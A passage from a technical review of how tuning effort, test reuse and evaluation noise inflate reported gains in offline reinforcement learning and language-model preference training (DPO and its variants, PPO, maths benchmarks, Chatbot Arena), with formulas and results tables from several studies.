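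A correct implementation can also produce a flat curve. Adema and colleagues ran FairDICE with the correct multiplication on a task in which a mining cart uses camera images to collect two kinds of ore while saving fuel. NSW stayed between 3.99 and 4.23 for values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 100. At $\beta = 100$, where the method should be close to plain imitation, it scored 4.05. The fairness mechanism therefore added at most about 0.2 to imitation's score, and even that is uncertain with three seeds. Comparing the method only with the recorded data, which averaged 1.24, would have greatly overstated the mechanism's contribution.

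The most useful comparison is with the same program with every imitation weight set to 1 and everything else, including the network and learning-rate schedule, unchanged. On the robot tasks, this would have reproduced FairDICE's published scores almost exactly. The benchmark's weaker behaviour cloning baseline could not reveal the problem because it also differed from FairDICE in other ways.

Training with negated rewards, as Li and colleagues did, would also have left the scores unchanged. This would not have proved that the code was wrong, because a correctly coded pessimistic algorithm can do well with wrong rewards on some datasets. An unambiguous test of the code is to swap two unequal weights in a single batch, which should change the policy's loss whenever the log-probabilities differ. A hospital could run this test in seconds without a simulator.

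## 2023 to 2026: what this means for reported gains in language-model alignment

Developers of language models also train on fixed collections of recorded preferences, and new training algorithms regularly appear with higher benchmark scores than the old ones. Several teams have rerun these algorithms side by side, and their results provide more direct evidence of which gains hold up than experiments on simulated robots do.

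### Direct preference optimisation

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect comparisons in which an annotator prefers one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$, for the same prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these comparisons and then use an algorithm such as PPO to train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

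Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The term in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. This term, multiplied by $\beta$, replaces the difference in total reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

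The two main hyperparameters are $\beta$ and the learning rate. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88% when the bracket reaches 20. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bracket has to reach 200 for the same probability, so the model moves much further from the reference model before the loss levels off. A high $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to the reference model, much as a heavy imitation term does in TD3+BC.

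Many variants change the loss. IPO pushes the bracket toward a fixed value, $1/(2\beta)$. SimPO drops the reference model, averages each answer's log-probabilities over its length, and sets a target minimum gap $\gamma$ between the two answers. ORPO compares the odds of the two answers and originally had no $\beta$.

### The benchmark as the test environment

In language-model alignment, the preference pairs correspond to the logs in offline RL. The test environment is a set of benchmark prompts and the person or model that judges the answers. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two common benchmarks, the judge is another language model and the score is a win rate.

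Language models differ from offline RL mainly in that trying them out is cheap and allowed. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can generate a thousand drafts and have its physicians read them without putting patients at risk. It can do this for 20 configurations and keep the best. The access effect is therefore an ordinary part of language-model development, although a hospital choosing treatment policies could not obtain it.

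Researchers may still tune their new method more thoroughly than the baseline. They may also choose a configuration using the same test whose score they report, which favors those that scored well by chance or that suit the judge's biases. Those biases can matter a lot. In Interconnects' *rlhf roundup 2024*, a developer describes PPO models that scored highly on AlpacaEval but were still long-winded and "a little unhinged", and warns against trusting such scores blindly.

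### What a badly chosen setting costs

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured DPO's sensitivity to hyperparameters in the most detail, in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, across a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$, and scored the results on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers, such as maths and science questions.

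For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the better model would win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO. Each setting had only one training seed, so some of the 295 points may be due to luck. Even so, a researcher who tuned a new loss but ran DPO at a poor setting could report a large gain for a loss that was no better than DPO.

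Copying DPO's settings from another paper does not make the comparison safe. Mahadik and colleagues found the best of nine settings on one preference dataset and then used it on another. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best of the nine settings and 1 is the worst. The last column of the table concerns a different question, namely how well the ranking of settings after about 30% of training matched the final one on the first dataset:

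| Model size (billions of parameters) | Regret of the copied setting | Rank correlation after 30% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes either. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings for the two smallest models were similar, but opposite to those for the three larger ones. This study used only two datasets, so it cannot show how common such reversals are.

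The preference data alone were a poor guide for choosing settings. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it picked the worst setting. One reason is that the loss depends on $\beta$. If the bracketed term in the loss is 20, the loss is 0.13 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.60 at $\beta = 0.01$, although the model's answers are the same. But even when learning rates were compared at a fixed $\beta$, the correlation with the benchmarks ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

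### Eight losses, each with its own search

How much of the difference between published methods survives tuning? Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave each of eight losses its own search over $\beta$ and, in most cases, the learning rate. All runs started from the same SFT model and used the same preference pairs. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the results on Arena-Hard were:

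| Loss | Type | Settings in the listed search | Best $\beta$ | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 20.9 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 19.1 |
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 15.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 15.1 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 13.5 |
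| SFT only | – | – | – | 2.6 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately. The margins of error are roughly 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the order of the top four methods is uncertain, but all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into a first and second group of four, so a random division would put the top four in the first group with probability 1/70, or 0.014.

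The pattern also appeared with Mistral 7B, a model from another family, on all three measures that Gorbatovski and colleagues used. It is unlikely to come from a few lucky runs, because in the 8-billion-parameter experiment every pairwise loss had a higher average AlpacaEval 2 score across its three best settings than any pointwise loss did. The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses therefore remains after tuning, although the methods' own papers had not emphasised it.

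The searches were slightly unequal, but this does not explain the result, because the pointwise losses had more tries. SimPO's count of seven understates the search behind it, because it relied on earlier tuning. Its ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ followed the recommendation in the original SimPO paper, and it ran at a single learning rate because the data and model size were the same as in earlier work. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate in the search, so a wider range might have raised their scores.

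The team chose settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores and reported those same scores. With a standard error of about 0.8 points, the best of 24 equally good settings would score up to 1.6 points too high on average. That is too little to explain the largest gaps between the two groups, but enough to change the order of entries with similar scores. The Arena-Hard scores are safer to rely on because that benchmark uses different prompts.

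Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, improved a lot once they had the same treatment as DPO. Both originally combined SFT and preference learning in one stage. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons in that form and 24.1% with a separate SFT stage before it. DPO won 23.4%, so a comparison with ORPO's original recipe would have put DPO almost nine points ahead. Adding the missing $\beta$ to ASFT raised its win rate on summarising Reddit posts by 43.4 points.

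On that summarisation task, which used a smaller model, all eight tuned losses had win rates between 87% and 93%, against 36% for SFT alone. Results on a harder dataset with the same small model also showed no clear difference between the losses. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters.

### Reasons to expect some real differences

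Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest why pairwise losses do better. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. Raising the scores to 8 and 6 leaves a pairwise loss unchanged because the gap is still 2. A pointwise loss changes, so training uses some of the model's limited capacity to fit the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which does not affect which answer is better. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones neither type of loss works well, so the difference should appear on tasks of medium difficulty. Their controlled experiments support this explanation, but they proposed it to fit a pattern they had already seen, and the pattern is better established than the explanation.

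Theory also gives reasons to expect differences between losses. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses how the learned policy depends on the loss, the policy that normalises the probabilities (DPO's reference model), and the policy that produced the answers in the dataset. It checks some of the predictions in a small summarisation experiment. If all three factors matter, two losses that tie on one dataset may perform differently on another whose answers come from a different source. A tie after equal tuning with one model and dataset therefore doesn't show that the losses are interchangeable.

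### One value of β for every method

Using the same settings for every method can be as unfair as tuning some methods more than others. In the table above, the best $\beta$ for SimPO is more than 3,000 times the best $\beta$ for NCA, so no single value could suit both.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in one program and used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to compare DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Standard DPO solved 49.8% of the problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found that no variant was significantly better and that SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, far less than using a larger model.

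SimPO's result probably reflects its settings more than the method itself. Li ran it with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a ratio $\gamma/\beta$ of 5, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues used the recommended ratio of 0.5. The loss gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of being preferred when its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) exceeds the rejected answer's by exactly this ratio. To reach that point at a ratio of 0.5, a typical token of the preferred answer has to be $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely as one in the rejected answer. At a ratio of 5 it has to be about 148 times as likely, so training keeps pushing towards a gap that ordinary text can hardly reach.

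The absence of significant winners is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test could easily miss a gain large enough for a paper to report. ORPO scored 53.9%, a lead of 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the strict threshold of 0.0026.

Twelve of the 20 methods also ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, because the component that shuffles the training data ignored the seed. Li found and fixed the fault, then retrained the main methods with three seeds each. In those runs IPO solved 52.2% of the problems and DPO 49.1%, a gap several times its standard error. IPO was therefore probably better than DPO at these settings, though tuning $\beta$ for each might remove the gap.

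The order reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, and SFT 76.4%. Much of this result depends on how the program marks answers. The strict rule counts an answer only if it is in the expected format, while a looser rule looks for the number elsewhere in the text. SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under the loose one, and SFT scored 3.9 points lower. Under the loose rule, SimPO's lead over SFT would shrink from 9.4 points to less than one. SimPO may have taught the model little more than how to format its answers, though that could still be useful to someone whose software has to read them.

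### PPO with a fixed number of trials

Comparisons between DPO and full RLHF disagree even more sharply. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming contests. The researchers had first looked for the details PPO depends on and identified three: normalising the estimated advantage of each answer, using large batches, and gradually updating the reference model during training.

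A year later, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 algorithms the same computing budget. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations per task, and consulted the algorithms' designers about the choices. DPO, IPO and several simple reinforcement-learning methods were among the best, but PPO was not.

Both results can be right, because the best algorithm can depend on how thoroughly researchers tune hyperparameters, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found in offline RL. The hyperparameter search for PPO covered the learning rate, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model and one other setting, so it left out all three details from the 2024 study.

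The two studies also tested different versions of DPO. Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collects new preferences during training, so their results do not show how DPO performs on a fixed dataset. Their models had only 2 billion parameters, and the judge that compared the final answers was right about 70% of the time. The best learning rate found for DPO was the lowest in the stated range on all three tasks, which suggests the search may have missed a better setting.

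### Small maths tests and repeated sampling

Some of the largest reported gains since 2025 are in mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer to set the reward, without relying on a subjective judge. But AIME'24, a popular test from an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each. The seeds changed only which answers the finished model sampled, yet scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Two evaluation programs gave the same score for one model and scores 4.5 points apart for another.

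They then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten seeds for the small tests. The table compares several of them with the model that each started from, in percentage points:

| Model | Training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
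| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| LIMR | reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.7 |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved clearly on the 2024 questions but not at all on the 2025 ones. DeepScaleR, Open Reasoner Zero and OpenThinker kept their gains, so the failures don't justify dismissing every reported improvement, or reinforcement learning as a whole.

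Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the lost gains to overfitting to AIME'24. Researchers may have chosen recipes and checkpoints by their AIME'24 scores, which would be the language-model version of tuning on the test environment. But the retest cannot rule out that the harder 2025 questions lowered the scores, or that a model's pretraining data included the 2024 questions and their solutions.

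### Higher scores from random rewards

The possibility that models had already seen the test questions became prominent after a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models by reinforcement learning with random or wrong rewards, and accuracy on maths tests surprisingly rose substantially. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin toss, a reward of 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and a reward for matching a wrong answer that the model itself often gives.

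Pessimism explained why offline RL succeeded with wrong rewards, but it cannot be the cause here because the model learns from answers it samples itself and has no recorded data to stay close to.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the unreliable results to contamination of the model's original training data with test questions. Almost any further training might then make the model more likely to recall a stored answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the further training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

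*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) places more emphasis on the training algorithm. GRPO, the usual choice for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how much each update can raise or lower a word's probability, and the limit on increases restricts unlikely words more. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit would be 1.08. Random rewards can therefore make a model even more likely to write what it already tended to write, which makes its answers less varied. If those answers were mostly right, its score goes up.

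The researchers believe their training questions were not in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. If so, contaminated training questions cannot explain their results, though a model could still have been trained on the test questions. The two explanations are also compatible, because a model that has memorised an answer will tend to give it more often once its output becomes less varied.

Whichever explanation is right, a paper about a new reward needs to compare training on that reward with training on random rewards, the same control as in offline RL. The comparison is especially useful for the Qwen2.5-Math models, in which the effect first appeared.

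### Private tests before a public score

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of its visitors, who pick the better of two anonymous answers to their own prompts. Nobody can memorise the test because the prompts keep changing, but developers can still use it to choose between versions of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies test several versions in private and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in early 2025.

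To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average. Rescoring the published version with new votes would remove this part of the gain.

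Real versions also differ in quality, so developers who can test several gain a further advantage by choosing the best. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Choosing the second is sensible development, and users may well prefer it, but the comparison is unfair to a competitor who has to submit one version without first seeing its score. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage but give inconsistent figures, about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another.

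A company that tests more versions also collects more of the Arena's prompts, which it can use for training. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Several members of the team disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their conclusions about favouritism therefore deserve careful checking, but their affiliation hardly affects the experiment with two identical models.

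"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) proposes that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private model versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Readers could then judge how much of a company's lead came from the number of versions it tested.

### Development tests and unseen tests

Language models are inexpensive to test, so their developers can divide the tests into a development set and an unseen set. They can compare as many settings as they like on the development set, for the baselines as well as the new method. They then fix every choice, run the unseen tests once, and report those scores whatever they are. If they change the method after seeing the scores, they need new unseen tests, just as they would need new held-out seeds.

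The tests used to choose settings should measure similar abilities to the tests reported. Mahadik and colleagues found that the four chat benchmarks ranked DPO settings fairly consistently, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size, so choosing on two of them and reporting the other two should work reasonably well. The fixed-answer tests ranked settings with little consistency, and for the 4-billion-parameter model their combined score was highest at a learning rate five times the best one for chat. A developer who tuned for chat and reported maths scores would mostly be measuring that mismatch.

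Mahadik and colleagues scored the chat answers with judges from two companies, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 or more for all but the smallest model. The result therefore does not depend on the quirks of one judge. Both judges could still share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, that only human readers would reveal.

AIME'25 worked as a partly unseen test because it was newer than the questions most developers had been using. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small tests, publishing code and outputs, and tuning sampling settings separately for each model, then keeping them the same across tasks. This treats the models equally but does not set aside separate questions for tuning, so every model's score may still be slightly too high.

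Tuning the baselines properly takes the most compute. Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,800 GPU-hours for DPO alone, including the evaluations. Their finding about partial training could reduce the compute needed, because a researcher could train every setting for 30% of the usual time and finish only the most promising ones. They also released the scores for every setting and checkpoint, so others can study search methods without repeating the runs. A reader with the same data for a rival loss could plot expected performance against the number of settings tried, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov did with NeoRL's scores.

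Another approach is to reduce the number of hyperparameters. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's two with one, which the user sets before training to a quantile of the reward gaps in the data. This calculation needs no benchmark, much as CQL's threshold could be set from value estimates on the logged data. The user still has to choose the quantile, and a fair test would fix that choice before anyone saw the scores.
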